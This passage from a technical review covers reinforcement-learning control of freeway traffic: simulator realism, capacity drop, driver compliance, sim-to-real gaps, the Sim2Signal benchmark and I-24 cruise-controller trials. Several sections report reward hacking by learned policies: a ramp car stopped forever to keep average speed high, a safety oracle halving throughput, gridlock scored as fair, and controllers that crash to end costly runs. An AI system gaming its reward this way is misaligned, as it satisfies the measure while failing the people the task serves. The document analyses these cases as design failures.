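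Studies of control often avoid these difficulties by creating a convenient wave. *Transforming Police-Car Swerving for Mitigating Isolated Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2026) simulates a single lane, 8 km long, and stops the first vehicle for 30 seconds. The resulting wave is clear, isolated and in a known place, and nobody can overtake the controlled car. Using a single lane is more reasonable here than in other studies, because a police car swerving across the whole freeway would block every lane. But real freeways often have several waves at once, and He and colleagues found that most strategies had been tested on only one.

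A controller can also produce traffic that nobody has measured. On the A12 freeway in the Netherlands, engineers tested an algorithm that lowers speed limits upstream of a wave so that fewer vehicles reach it. According to He and colleagues, it dissolved some waves, but new ones formed behind the slowed traffic because the engineers had chosen too high a density for the slowed vehicles. Calibration on ordinary days could not have given them the right value, since that combination of speed and density had not occurred on the road before. After they lowered the density, most of the new waves disappeared.

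### Lane changes

In SUMO's default lane-change model, a vehicle moves to the next lane instantly, as *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) explains. A real lane change takes several seconds, during which drivers in both lanes may have to adjust. That paper instead uses SUMO's optional model, in which lane changes are gradual.

Simulated traffic can also differ from real traffic because of when vehicles change lanes. *Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA* (2025) compared a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, with recordings from one mile of I-24. The results broadly agreed, but in one scenario the simulated traffic flowed better than the real traffic because CARLA moved vehicles out of the carpool lane into less congested lanes.

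Even simulators built for similar purposes can produce different traffic. *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023) compared SUMO with CityFlow, a faster program for training signal controllers. Vehicles in CityFlow change lanes only to follow their route, while those in SUMO also do so to overtake. The study used the same city networks and traffic in both simulators, and the same car-following rules where possible. It then compared quantities that RL policies typically observe, such as vehicle counts and queues in each lane. All of them differed by significantly more than zero, but this test is easy to pass because the measures of difference cannot be negative. The study also had no road data to show which simulator was closer to reality.

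Lane changes affect freeway traffic most at merges. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) simulated a two-lane freeway with an on-ramp and varied how long drivers tolerate a short gap after a lane change. When drivers tolerated it longer, fewer and weaker waves started at the merge, and the capacity drop was smaller. This parameter therefore affects how much delay a controller could prevent.

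### What the capacity drop is worth

Suppose a lane can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour until traffic breaks down, and 1,800 afterwards. Demand is 1,950 for one hour and then 1,500. An abrupt merge at the start of the hour triggers a breakdown. Each hour, 150 more vehicles arrive than get through, so after one hour 150 are waiting. The queue then shrinks by 300 vehicles an hour and is gone after another 30 minutes. The total delay is the area under the graph of queue length against time:

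$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times150\times1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times150\times0.5 = 112.5 \text{ vehicle-hours}.$$

The 2,700 vehicles that pass during those 90 minutes lose an average of 2.5 minutes each. A controller that prevents the breakdown could save all of that time.

In a simulator without a capacity drop, the lane still carries 2,000 vehicles after the abrupt merge, and no queue forms. There is nothing for the controller to save. The size of the drop also matters a great deal:

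| Flow after breakdown (vehicles/hour) | Drop | Longest queue (vehicles) | Time to clear after the peak | Delay (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1,900 | 5% | 50 | 7.5 minutes | 28 |
| 1,800 | 10% | 150 | 30 minutes | 113 |
| 1,700 | 15% | 250 | 75 minutes | 281 |

Doubling the capacity drop from 5% to 10% quadruples the delay. On a real road the delay can be even larger, because a long queue also holds up drivers who want to exit before the bottleneck, as *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop* (2013) points out.

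Measurements do not settle which row is right. *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects* (2026) notes that the flow out of a queue varies between types of bottleneck and over time at the same bottleneck, and cites evidence that the capacity drop grows with the amount of merging traffic. Some sites may have no drop at all. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) describes a study by Anderson and Davis (2020) that covered several hundred days at three Californian bottlenecks and found no evidence of a drop. A researcher who assumes a 10% drop at every bottleneck would overestimate the savings from control on some roads.

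Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their policy for I-24 in a simulation without a capacity drop, and queues were shortest with no control. When drivers fully obeyed the speed limits, the longest queue under the learned policy was four times as long as with no control. They acknowledge that this result follows from the model, in which slowing traffic could not improve throughput. It is not evidence that the policy would lengthen queues fourfold on a road where capacity does drop.

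### How many drivers obey

Simulators usually represent compliance with a speed-limit sign as a single number, the share of drivers who obey it, and assume the rest ignore it. Real drivers may slow only partway to the posted limit, or get stuck behind someone who obeys it.

A speed limit needs high compliance to protect a bottleneck. At 65 mph, a flow of 1,950 vehicles an hour per lane means 30 vehicles per mile. At 40 mph, the same flow means about 49 vehicles per mile. If everyone obeys, each mile of controlled road therefore holds back 19 vehicles per lane, enough to cut the flow into the bottleneck by about 12% for five minutes. If only 5% obey and the rest can pass them, it holds back about one. The true effect of 5% compliance would be somewhere in between, because many drivers in dense traffic cannot pass the slower vehicles.

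Using speed limits to warn drivers of a queue works even when few of them comply. A driver who eases off at the sign reaches the tail of the queue at a lower speed, even if everyone else ignores the limit, and benefits without having to slow to the posted speed. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues, who used the variation in speed between neighbouring sensors as a stand-in for crash risk, fit this argument. The learned policy reduced that variation from 0.43 to 0.18 in a test where few drivers complied, and from 0.41 to 0.15 in one where all did. The tests also differed in road layout and demand, so they don't isolate the effect of compliance.

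The field evidence they cite covers the results of variable speed limits rather than whether drivers obey them. On Interstate 5 in Seattle, crashes fell significantly after variable limits came into use. Evidence for higher throughput comes mainly from simulation, and they say it needs more field experiments. Avoiding a capacity drop requires high compliance, which they thought would be hard to achieve in the southern United States, and they designed their policy to improve safety without adding too much delay. They still planned to measure how drivers on I-24 respond to the signs.

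### Policies that exploit the simulator

Training reinforces any behaviour that works in the simulator, even if it would be useless or dangerous on a road. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, distinguishes simulator bugs, which let a policy do something impossible, from reward hacking, where the policy exploits a loophole in the reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) documents a case of reward hacking in simulated traffic. Cars merged onto a highway from a ramp, and a learned policy controlled some of them. The aim was to shorten the average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. The policy learned to stop a car on the ramp forever, which kept highway traffic fast and the average speed high, but the cars stuck behind it never arrived. The simulator worked correctly, so the case shows how thoroughly a policy can exploit a mistake in its reward, but it doesn't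 show that a policy has exploited a simulator bug.

Clear cases of a freeway policy exploiting a simulator bug are harder to find, but policies have obvious opportunities to do so. IDM drivers avoid collisions by design, except when they would have to brake harder than is physically possible. A policy that switches a speed-limit sign between 70 and 30 would therefore cause few or no crashes in training. Zhou and colleagues consider IDM unsuitable for judging safety. Instant lane changes in simulation could also let a policy depend on merges that real drivers would not manage.

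If a simulator measures delay only on the stretch of road it models, a policy can improve its score by making the queue extend beyond that stretch. Zhang and colleagues lowered the traffic demand in two of their tests to keep the queue inside the modelled area.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the real measures of success separately from the reward. In the ramp example, travel times that included the waiting cars would have exposed the problem at once. It also suggests checking whether a simple hand-written policy can reproduce the behaviour when a bug is suspected.

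### Weather, trucks, crashes and sensors

A policy trained in simulation with a single dry-weather capacity will often face a different capacity on a real freeway. The 2009 paper on congested traffic found that the flow out of jams on the German A5 near Frankfurt varied with visibility and the share of trucks, and was generally lower on wet roads.

Crashes close lanes at unpredictable places and times, but many test scenarios leave them out. These tests can also miss a controller's safety benefits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fewer crashes could make up for the longer queues their policy caused, but they could not test this because their simulated scenarios included no crashes.

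Simulated sensors are usually more reliable than real ones. They report every interval and never get stuck on one value, whereas a real sensor may show free-flowing traffic in the middle of a jam. Sensor layout can also differ. In the I-24 simulation, each sign had one sensor, but the real road often has several between two signs, so the researchers had to add a rule for choosing which one the policy uses.

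### When a simulator can still rank controllers

The best defence of simulation is that it only has to put controllers in the right order. An engineer choosing between two of them can accept a wrong estimate of the time saved if the better one still comes out ahead. Let $\hat{B}_1$ and $\hat{B}_2$ be the simulated benefits of two controllers and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the errors in them. The order is certain to be correct if

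$$|e_1-e_2| < |\hat{B}_1-\hat{B}_2|.$$

The errors can be large as long as they are similar for both controllers.

In the bottleneck example, suppose controllers A and B both always prevent the breakdown, but A delays drivers by 20 vehicle-hours in doing so and B by 30. With a 10% capacity drop, A saves 93 vehicle-hours compared with no control and B saves 83. With a 5% drop, A saves 8 and B loses 2. With no drop, A loses 20 and B loses 30. A is better than B by 10 in all three cases, so any of the three simulators would rank them correctly. But how either controller compares with no control depends entirely on the drop, and an agency deciding whether to install one needs that comparison.

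The same would happen if A prevented breakdowns and B only warned drivers. A simulator without a capacity drop would not show A's main benefit and could rank the two in the wrong order. The defence is strongest for controllers that act on traffic in the same way, such as two versions of one policy, and weakest when one controller depends on something the simulator leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that a wrong assumption can change a controller's estimated benefit without changing its ranking. They compared the learned policy with the rule then in use on I-24, which sets limits close to the slowest speed measured nearby. The policy's maximum queue was 17%, 57% and 46% shorter at compliance rates of 5%, 50% and 100%, respectively. However, all these tests used the same simulator and default driver model, so they provide little evidence about the effect of errors in how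 the simulator models following or merging.

Theory also gives some reason for optimism. The 2009 paper sorts traffic models into classes that produce the same kinds of congestion under similar conditions, and argues that researchers can use any model within the right class. It also warns that a model can reproduce the congestion patterns and still be wrong about individual vehicles. A speed-limit policy that uses averages from roadside sensors may tolerate such errors better than one that drives a car in response to the vehicle directly ahead.

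The most direct test would be to run the same controllers in a simulator and on a road and compare the rankings, but there have been so few road trials that hardly any data exist for this. An easier check is to repeat the simulated comparison with different capacity drops, compliance rates and driver models, preferably including a model with random behaviour. If the ranking changes within the plausible range of these assumptions, the simulation does not show which controller is better. A stable ranking deserves more confidence, though all the versions could still share an error that these variations don't test.

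## What happens when a policy meets conditions it was not trained on

A policy may do worse on the road than in the simulator for several reasons. The simulated drivers may be unrealistic, sensor readings may differ from the simulated ones, signs may change late, or the agency may want something that the reward didn't measure. Researchers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. It helps to treat the causes separately, because fixing bad sensors doesn't make signs change on time. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of each cause on a freeway, and the best available measurements come from simulations of city traffic signals.

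### Four places where the road can differ

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, sort the causes of the gap by the parts of the Markov decision process. Let $s$ be the true state of the traffic and $a$ the action that the policy requests. The simulator and the road can then differ in four ways:

- observation, $o = h(s)$: what the sensors report about the true state;
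- action, $\tilde a = g(a)$: what the equipment does when the policy requests $a$;
- transition, $T(s' \mid s, \tilde a)$: how the traffic responds;
- reward, $R$: what counts as a good result.

The speed-limit policy on I-24 was trained on sensor data that arrived once a minute, but the freeway's radar sensors report every 30 seconds (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*). Shorter averages fluctuate more. If traffic passes a sensor at 60 mph for half a minute and at 20 mph for the next half, the one-minute average is about 40, but the 30-second readings are 60 and 20. Jumps like that will rarely appear in training data made of one-minute averages. Sensors also fail. *Sim2Signal* cites a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors, which are wires in the road surface that register passing vehicles.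 A quarter of them sent no data, and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average.

A sign that changes late is an example of an action gap. At 70 mph a driver covers almost 0.6 miles in 30 seconds, and the I-24 signs are roughly half a mile apart, so a limit that appears 30 seconds late misses some of the drivers it was meant for. The I-24 control room's software checks every limit before posting it, which must take some time, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how long. Agency rules that override the policy's choice also create an action gap if the simulator did not include them.

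The transition gap includes any difference between how drivers respond in training and on a real freeway. On I-24, for example, the share of drivers who obey the signs may differ from the 5% assumed in training.

Even if the simulator is perfect, the reward used in training can differ from what the agency wants. A policy trained to minimise travel time may leave the limit at 70 mph upstream of a queue because slowing drivers there saves no time. An agency that mainly wants to warn drivers would consider that a failure. On I-24, the agency also requires posted limits to stay close to actual traffic speeds so that they are easy to explain to motorists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement rules out some designs for dissipating traffic waves.

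The categories overlap. A sign that updates late could count as a change in the action or in the traffic's response to it, and Da and colleagues point out that a delayed action also changes the reward. The categories are still useful to engineers because each requires different measurements before a trial.

### How Sim2Signal measures the gap

*Sim2Signal*, a benchmark from September 2026, creates one kind of gap at a time and measures the damage. Its policies control city signals. They train in the simulator CityFlow and then run in SUMO, which plays the part of the real world. The researchers gave both simulators the same roads, traffic demand and signal settings. They then adjusted the vehicles until a trained policy produced nearly the same travel times in both, with differences of 0.3 to 19 seconds. Only then did they change something in SUMO. The measure is

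$$\Delta = m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{sim}},$$

where $m$ is the average travel time, so a positive $\Delta$ means that the policy did worse in the "real" environment. (Da and colleagues subtract the other way round.)

The benchmark has ten road networks, each with 1 to 16 signals, from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Of its 33 gap settings, 16 corrupt the observations, 9 interfere with the actions, 4 change how vehicles drive and 4 change the objective. The researchers tested 18 mitigation methods against these settings on two base controllers. One is DQN, a standard RL algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action and picks the highest. The other, PressLight, applies RL to an older signal rule based on the difference between upstream and downstream queues. The benchmark comprises 3,760 runs.

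Every mitigation method started from the same trained policy and could use up to 300 more one-hour runs, at most 100 of them in SUMO. The alternative, direct transfer, is to run the trained policy in SUMO unchanged.

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the average trip under the DQN policy on the 16-signal Tempe network. In the training simulator, the average trip took 76 seconds.

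| Change in the "real" environment | No mitigation | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors in the sensor readings (standard deviation 5) | 54.2 | 22.5 | 129.9 |
| Sensors cover only the last 20 m before the signal | 593.8 | 250.5 | 733.2 |
| Each lane's sensor has a 20% chance of being dead | 13.9 | 35.0 | 158.6 |
| Signal changes take effect 20 s late | 477.8 | 18.6 | 313.6 |
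| About 43% of signal changes forbidden | 183.4 | 53.5 | 149.3 |
| Drivers accelerate and brake as in rain | 31.2 | 24.9 | 40.1 |

In SUMO, trips on this network average 133 seconds with an ordinary timer that ignores all sensors. The learned policy cuts that to 82 seconds when conditions match its training, and it still beats the timer when a fifth of the sensors are dead. With the short sensor range, however, its average trip takes 670 seconds. The best mitigation method reduces that to 327 seconds, still more than twice the timer's average. A road agency weighing a learned policy against its existing system would care more about this comparison than about $\Delta$.

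Performance tends to suffer most on congested networks. At the single signal in Bullhead City, a sensor range of 100 m raised the average travel time from 118 seconds to 2,333, and only 81 vehicles got through in an hour, compared with 1,374 before. The same change added 6 seconds at the least congested signal, in Ingolstadt. Tempe's single signal is an exception, with some of the smallest gaps despite being the second most congested of the ten. The overall pattern is a concern for freeway control, which is meant for roads near capacity.

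### Late actions

Delay had the highest median gap of any kind of change. In the Tempe example, a 20-second delay made trips more than seven times as long as in training, probably because the policy overcorrected. The policy makes a decision every 10 seconds. If the sensors show a long queue from the north, it requests a green light for that queue. Ten seconds later the queue is still there, because the green has not started, so the policy requests it again. When the queue clears, the green time from the later requests is still to come.

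Delay was also the easiest gap to repair. The best methods predict what the traffic will look like when the new action takes effect, and choose an action for that state. In a method called Delayed-Q, this works as follows with a delay of two decisions:

1. The program keeps a list of the actions it has requested that have not yet taken effect, $a_{t-2}$ and $a_{t-1}$.
2. A model $f$, learned from experience, predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
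3. The program applies the model once for each pending action: $\hat s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_{t-2})$, then $\hat s_{t+2} = f(\hat s_{t+1}, a_{t-1})$.
4. The policy chooses its new action for $\hat s_{t+2}$ instead of $s_t$.

PRLight, a related method, predicts the later traffic in a single step and uses information from neighbouring intersections.

Training with the delay, but without prediction, helped much less. Oblivious-Q, a method trained this way, still added 314 seconds in the Tempe example, practically the same as a method trained for longer with no delay (313 seconds). The delay violates the Markov assumption because the next state depends on actions that are still pending. The current sensor readings do not include those actions, so more training cannot make up for the missing information.

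Delayed-Q reduced the gap in all 80 combinations of network, delay and base controller, and PRLight reduced it in 79. Both methods assumed a delay of 20 seconds, yet they also helped when the real delay was 60. Results for other kinds of gap are less consistent. The improvement was sometimes small. At Hangzhou's single signal with DQN, PRLight cut the added time only from 243 to 212 seconds.

Sign delay probably matters less for variable speed limits. The I-24 policy decides every 30 seconds, so a 20-second delay would never leave more than one decision pending. The tail of a queue moving upstream at 15 km/h travels only 125 metres in 30 seconds, so a limit that was right half a minute ago will usually still suit the next drivers. Delay would do more harm to a controller that has to time its actions closely, for example to dissolve a particular wave.

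### Domain randomisation

The simplest way to prepare a policy for unknown conditions is to train it in many different simulators. This is called domain randomisation. For the driving behaviour in *Sim2Signal*, the steps are:

1. Choose the parameters to vary, here the time gap between vehicles, the minimum distance, acceleration, braking and vehicle length.
2. Before each simulated hour, draw a new value for each. The time gap, for example, comes from a bell curve with a mean of 2.1 seconds, limited to between 0.5 and 5.
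3. Run the policy for that hour and update it as usual.
4. After 300 hours, deploy the policy unchanged.

If $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings and $J(\pi, \xi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under them, this training looks for the policy that maximises the average,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big].$$

Randomizing the training conditions requires no data from the real environment, which makes it attractive for freeways. The I-24 researchers could have drawn a new compliance rate for each run, say between 2% and 60%, instead of using a fixed one, and varied the drivers' following distances as well.

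But a policy that works on average across many conditions may do poorly in the ones that actually occur. At the Ingolstadt signal, where the sensor range of 100 m had added only 6 seconds, the DQN policy with domain randomisation added 124. Training for noise, dead sensors and ranges as short as 1 m made the policy worse in a situation where almost nothing was wrong. The researcher also has to guess what range of conditions to train on. In these tests, training covered sensor failure rates of 10 to 30%, but two of the test settings used 50% and 70%.

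Randomising training conditions over very wide ranges can prevent the policy from learning anything useful. Da and colleagues report that heavy randomisation can destabilise training. They describe a remedy from robotics, which is to start with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves.

For changes in driving behaviour, domain randomisation did about as well as methods that use data from the "real" environment. It reduced the DQN policy's gap from 87 seconds to 33 on Hangzhou's 16-signal network in rain, but raised PressLight's gap from 16 seconds to 51 at the Bullhead City signal with heavily loaded vehicles.

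### Grounded action transformation

A different approach is to correct the simulator with data from the road while the policy trains. Grounded action transformation does so without changing the simulator's code. It replaces the policy's action with another one that makes the simulated traffic react as the real traffic would:

1. Run the policy in the real environment and record each state, the action and the state that followed.
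2. Fit a forward model $f_{\text{real}}$, which predicts the next real state from the current state and action.
3. Fit an inverse model $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}$ on simulated data. Given a state and the state that should follow, it returns the action that would produce the change in the simulator.
4. During training, whenever the policy chooses $a$, carry out this action in the simulator instead:

$$\hat a = f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s,\; f_{\text{real}}(s, a)\big).$$

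Suppose traffic is moving at 65 mph and a policy posts a limit of 40. On the real road, few drivers obey, and the average speed drops only to 62. In the simulator, a limit of 40 would reduce the average speed to 50, while a limit of 60 would reduce it to 62. So the method applies a limit of 60 in the simulator each time the policy chooses 40, and the policy learns that posting 40 has little effect.

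This works only if some action in the simulator reproduces what happens on the road. If the simulator does not model the capacity drop, no speed limit will produce it. The method also needs real data on each action, so an agency would have to post a 40 mph limit in moderate traffic to learn how drivers respond to it. *Sim2Signal* used 100 one-hour runs in SUMO, which required only computing time. To collect as much data on a freeway, the agency would have to let an uncorrected policy control live traffic for 100 hours.

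When driving behaviour changed, the basic method recovered almost none of the lost performance at the median. With heavily loaded vehicles on Cologne's three-signal network, it increased the DQN policy's gap from 183 seconds to 340, while a version that models neighbouring intersections together reduced the gap to 61. The method did better when certain signal switches were forbidden, especially when combined with a filter that limited the policy to permitted actions.

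The benchmark's other method for changed driving, parameter-space domain adaptation, is close to ordinary calibration. It estimates the five driving parameters from runs in SUMO, then trains the policy in simulators with those values. It recovered about as much performance as domain randomisation, so the 100 "real" hours gave little extra benefit.

### Estimating the change or ignoring it

*Sim2Signal* finds that the most successful methods usually estimate what has changed. Delay-aware prediction, for example, estimates the future state. For bad sensors, reconstruction had the lowest median gap. It trains a neural network to recover clean readings from corrupted ones before the policy uses them. Four other methods, which train a network to produce the same summary of the readings whether or not they are corrupted, had larger median gaps.

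Han and Feng (2026) prove in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that a policy which cannot tell two environments apart must perform below the optimum in at least one of them if they call for different actions. Suppose the sensors give the same reading on a dry day and a wet one, but the best speed limit is 60 mph in the dry and 50 in the wet, and the wrong choice reduces performance by at least $\delta$. A policy that posts 60 with probability $p$ loses at least $p\,\delta$ on average in the wet and $(1-p)\,\delta$ in the dry. At least one of these losses is $\delta/2$ or more, however much the policy has trained, unless a rain sensor lets it tell the two conditions apart.

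Estimating what changed is a sensible default, but it has many exceptions. A policy can safely ignore the change if the same action is best in both environments. Estimation also works only if the data contain some trace of the change. In the Tempe example with the 20-metre sensor range, domain randomisation (251 seconds) beat reconstruction (441 seconds), perhaps because the sensors recorded nothing about vehicles further back. Domain randomisation with the action filter also did best against forbidden signal switches.

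### When mitigation makes a policy worse

Dead sensors did the least harm of the three kinds of sensor problem, and mitigation often increased that harm. When each sensor at Tempe's single signal had a 50% chance of failing, the unchanged DQN policy added 12 seconds, while the six mitigation methods added between 90 and 342 seconds.

Part of this may be luck. The benchmark draws the dead sensors at random and evaluates direct transfer only once. At four of the five single intersections, the DQN policy's result is identical for failure rates of 5% and 20%, which suggests that the same sensors failed in both runs. If those sensors were unimportant, direct transfer looks better than it should. But the scoring favours mitigation, because it averages each method's best five evaluations in SUMO. An agency could not choose among policies that way without trying them all on its road.

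Changes in the objective were also hard to correct for. The researchers scored the policies on a weighted sum of penalties, such as those for queues, emissions and near-collisions, using weights that the policies had not trained on. The methods received only a total score after each run. Travel time no longer measures success when the objective changes, so the benchmark uses regret, the difference between a policy's score and that of an "oracle" trained directly on the true objective in SUMO.

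The best method, reward inference, trains several short test policies and runs them in SUMO. It then uses regression to infer the hidden weights from their scores and retrains in the simulator. On the 16-signal Tempe network, with an objective based on queues, delay and waiting, reward inference and direct transfer both had a regret of 0.70, while the two other methods had 1.81 and 2.10. Reward inference can never do worse than direct transfer because it keeps the original policy as a candidate. In 38 of the 80 cases, its score was identical to the original policy's.

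The benchmark also produced two cases of reward hacking. At the Cologne signal, the oracle for the safety objective reduced near-collisions by letting through 1,001 vehicles an hour instead of 1,994, and the average trip took 371 seconds instead of 55. An early version of the fairness objective gave gridlock a good score because every approach was served equally badly, so the researchers had to add a penalty for waiting.

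### How much of this applies to freeways

SUMO is also a simulator, so *Sim2Signal* shows only how policies respond to changes that its designers thought of, at sizes they chose. The real world may contain others. Apart from a few settings that combine sensor faults, *Sim2Signal* tests one kind of gap at a time, whereas a freeway policy would meet all four kinds together. The two simulators were also matched beforehand, an advantage that no road trial has.

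Each result comes from a single run with one random seed, and some of the numbers look erratic. In the Tempe example, a 40-second delay added 667 seconds, while a 60-second delay added only 450. At the Bullhead City signal in rain, DQN's gap was 2,029 seconds and PressLight's was 20. According to the benchmark, the two base controllers agree within a factor of two in 76% of cases, but this is with the best mitigation method applied in each case, and untreated policies can evidently differ far more. A freeway agency could learn little from these tables about how its own policy would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

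Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but many ignore a variable speed limit. Uncertainty about drivers' responses may therefore matter more on a freeway than it did in this benchmark of city signals, and delay may matter less. The finding most likely to carry over to freeways is that a gap's size is a poor predictor of how easy it is to repair.

### Comparing simulated and real sensor data on I-24

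The only measurement of this kind from a freeway is of the policy's inputs. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and 1,000 from the westbound peak hour on each of ten days on I-24, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between each pair of the 20 datasets.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the points of one dataset to turn it into the other. For two datasets of the same size $n$, its most common form is

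$$W(X, Y) = \min_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert x_i - y_{\sigma(i)} \big\rVert,$$

where $\sigma$ pairs each point in $X$ with a different point in $Y$, and the minimum picks the pairing with the shortest average distance. If the simulator gives speeds of 30, 50 and 70 mph and the road gives 34, 50 and 60, the best pairing has differences of 4, 0 and 10, and the distance is about 4.7 mph. On I-24, the distance combines all five of the policy's inputs.

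The simulated datasets were very close to each other, the real days differed more from one another, and the distances between simulated and real data were the largest. Zhang and colleagues show this as a heat map without giving the values. The policy therefore worked with data unlike its training data, but part of the difference may come from traffic demand rather than from how well the simulator imitates drivers. The researchers chose the simulated demand, and heavier traffic on the real road would increase the distance even if the simulated drivers behaved exactly like real ones.

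The size of a shift in the inputs also does not measure how much performance the policy lost. Suppose a policy posts 70 mph when traffic is faster than 55 mph and posts 50 mph otherwise. If free-flowing traffic averages 68 mph in the simulator and 62 mph on the road, the readings shift by 6 mph and no decision changes. If the averages are 56 and 54 mph, the shift is only 2 mph, but most decisions may change. The policy could even fail with no shift in its inputs. The I-24 policy's fifth input is the limit it intends for the next sign downstream, whether or not that sign has changed yet. If the signs were slow to change and few drivers obeyed them anyway, the inputs would look normal while the warnings came too late.

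Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy is robust to the mismatch. They base this on how often its choice reached the sign without a safety guard overriding it, which was 93% of the time in the westbound morning peak at signs with the usual 70 mph maximum. This shows that the policy's choices mostly stayed within the agency's rules on unfamiliar data, but it does not measure the effect on travel times or crashes. Calculating $\Delta$ for I-24 would require simulating a real day with the same demand, weather and incidents, then comparing the simulated and real travel times under the same policy. Any error in the simulation would also be included in $\Delta$.

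## Controllers trained on recorded driving, and the 100-vehicle test

Training controllers on recorded traffic is one way to reduce the differences between simulated and real driving. CIRCLES, a consortium of American universities, used recordings from I-24 to train cruise controllers that smooth stop-and-go waves. In November 2022 it tested them on the same freeway with 100 cars.

### Replaying a recorded drive

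In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) simulated I-24 by replaying real drives, which avoided most of the months of calibration a conventional simulation would have needed. The recordings came from an instrumented car that logged its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them along a 14.5 km stretch of the freeway. In the simulator, the first vehicle repeats one of these drives exactly. One car under the learned policy follows it, then 24 simulated human drivers, all in a single lane. When the first vehicle brakes for a wave, the car under the learned policy has to respond, and the simulator calculates how much of the disturbance reaches the 24 cars behind.

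The researchers trained the policy on only four recordings, chosen because they contained waves. Each lasts between 8 and 20 minutes, so the policy learned from at most 80 minutes of real driving. Every training run replayed a random 50-second piece of one recording. Training took about six hours on 90 processors. The researchers then evaluated the policy on six other recordings, replayed in full.

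Only an estimated 50 to 100 of the 871 miles of driving collected were in stop-and-go traffic, according to project slides published by the US Department of Energy.

Replay makes the waves at the front of the line realistic, but the drivers behind still follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following rule described earlier. The savings depend on the model's parameters, which Lichtlé and colleagues chose so that waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s (65 km/h). *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024), the consortium's main paper on the learned policies, lists the values. At 36 km/h, they make the left side of IDM's stability condition about 0.18 and the right side 0.15, so each simulated driver slightly amplifies a slow disturbance.

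### Observations, reward and safety limits

The policy's inputs are the car's current speed, its speeds over the last half second, the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it. A separate program called the speed planner also supplies target speeds for the car's present position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead. The policy outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s², which it updates once a second during training.

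Two fixed rules can override that output. With $v$ for the car's speed and $v_{\text{lead}}$ for the speed of the car ahead, they apply when the gap $h$ leaves the range between

$$h_{\min} = 6\left[v\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)+1-v_{\text{lead}}\right] \quad\text{and}\quad h_{\max} = \max(120,\; 6v).$$

Below $h_{\min}$ the car brakes as hard as the rules allow, and above $h_{\max}$ it accelerates to close the gap. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the policy controls the car when the gap is between 30 and 180 m. At 10 m/s, the range is 14 to 120 m. The policy receives both limits as inputs.

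The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\frac{c_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_t^i - c_2 a_t^2 - c_3\,\mathbb{1}\big[h_t \notin [h_{\min}, h_{\max}]\big] - c_4\frac{h_t}{v_t}.$$

The first term is the average fuel use of the car with the learned controller and the 24 cars behind it. The second penalises strong acceleration and braking. The third is a fixed penalty that applies whenever one of the override rules does. The fourth discourages long gaps, and applies only when the gap is over 10 m and the speed is over 1 m/s.

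The designers needed the penalties because the surest way to save fuel is to stop. Jang and colleagues first used a reward that counted only the learned car's own fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars opened huge gaps and crashed. Every second of driving reduced the total reward, so a crash that ended the run left it higher than carrying on would have. A penalty for bad gaps did not solve the problem, and most of the resulting controllers used more fuel than human drivers. The crashes stopped after the researchers added the fuel use of the cars behind to the reward and made the training runs longer. The policy then kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so they added the penalty on long gaps.

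### Simulated fuel savings

Lichtlé and colleagues evaluated the policy with 200 vehicles behind the recorded leader. The table shows how much the average miles per gallon of all vehicles rose when the policy drove eight of them (4%), compared with a line of only simulated human drivers.

| Recording | No lane changes | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (free flow) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
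| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% |

The paper's headline saving of over 15% comes from recording 6. The average saving across the six recordings is 11.1% without lane changes and 9.2% with them. If these figures are increases in miles per gallon, as the paper defines them, they overstate the fuel saved, because driving 15.4% farther on each gallon uses 13.3% less fuel for the same distance.

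The gain on recording 6 came with a 5% drop in throughput, because cars using the learned controller leave long gaps. Allowing longer gaps would save more fuel but reduce throughput further. The speed planner contributed little in these simulations. Without its target speeds, the gain on recording 6 was 16.9% instead of 20.0%.

Recording 1 has few waves to smooth, so its gain of 4 to 6% must have another cause. The cars using the learned controller may have driven more slowly, which saves fuel at freeway speeds. A later policy saved fuel this way in a free-flow test by Jang and colleagues, cutting fuel use per mile by 25 to 29% but slowing traffic by 28 to 34%.

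### What replay leaves out

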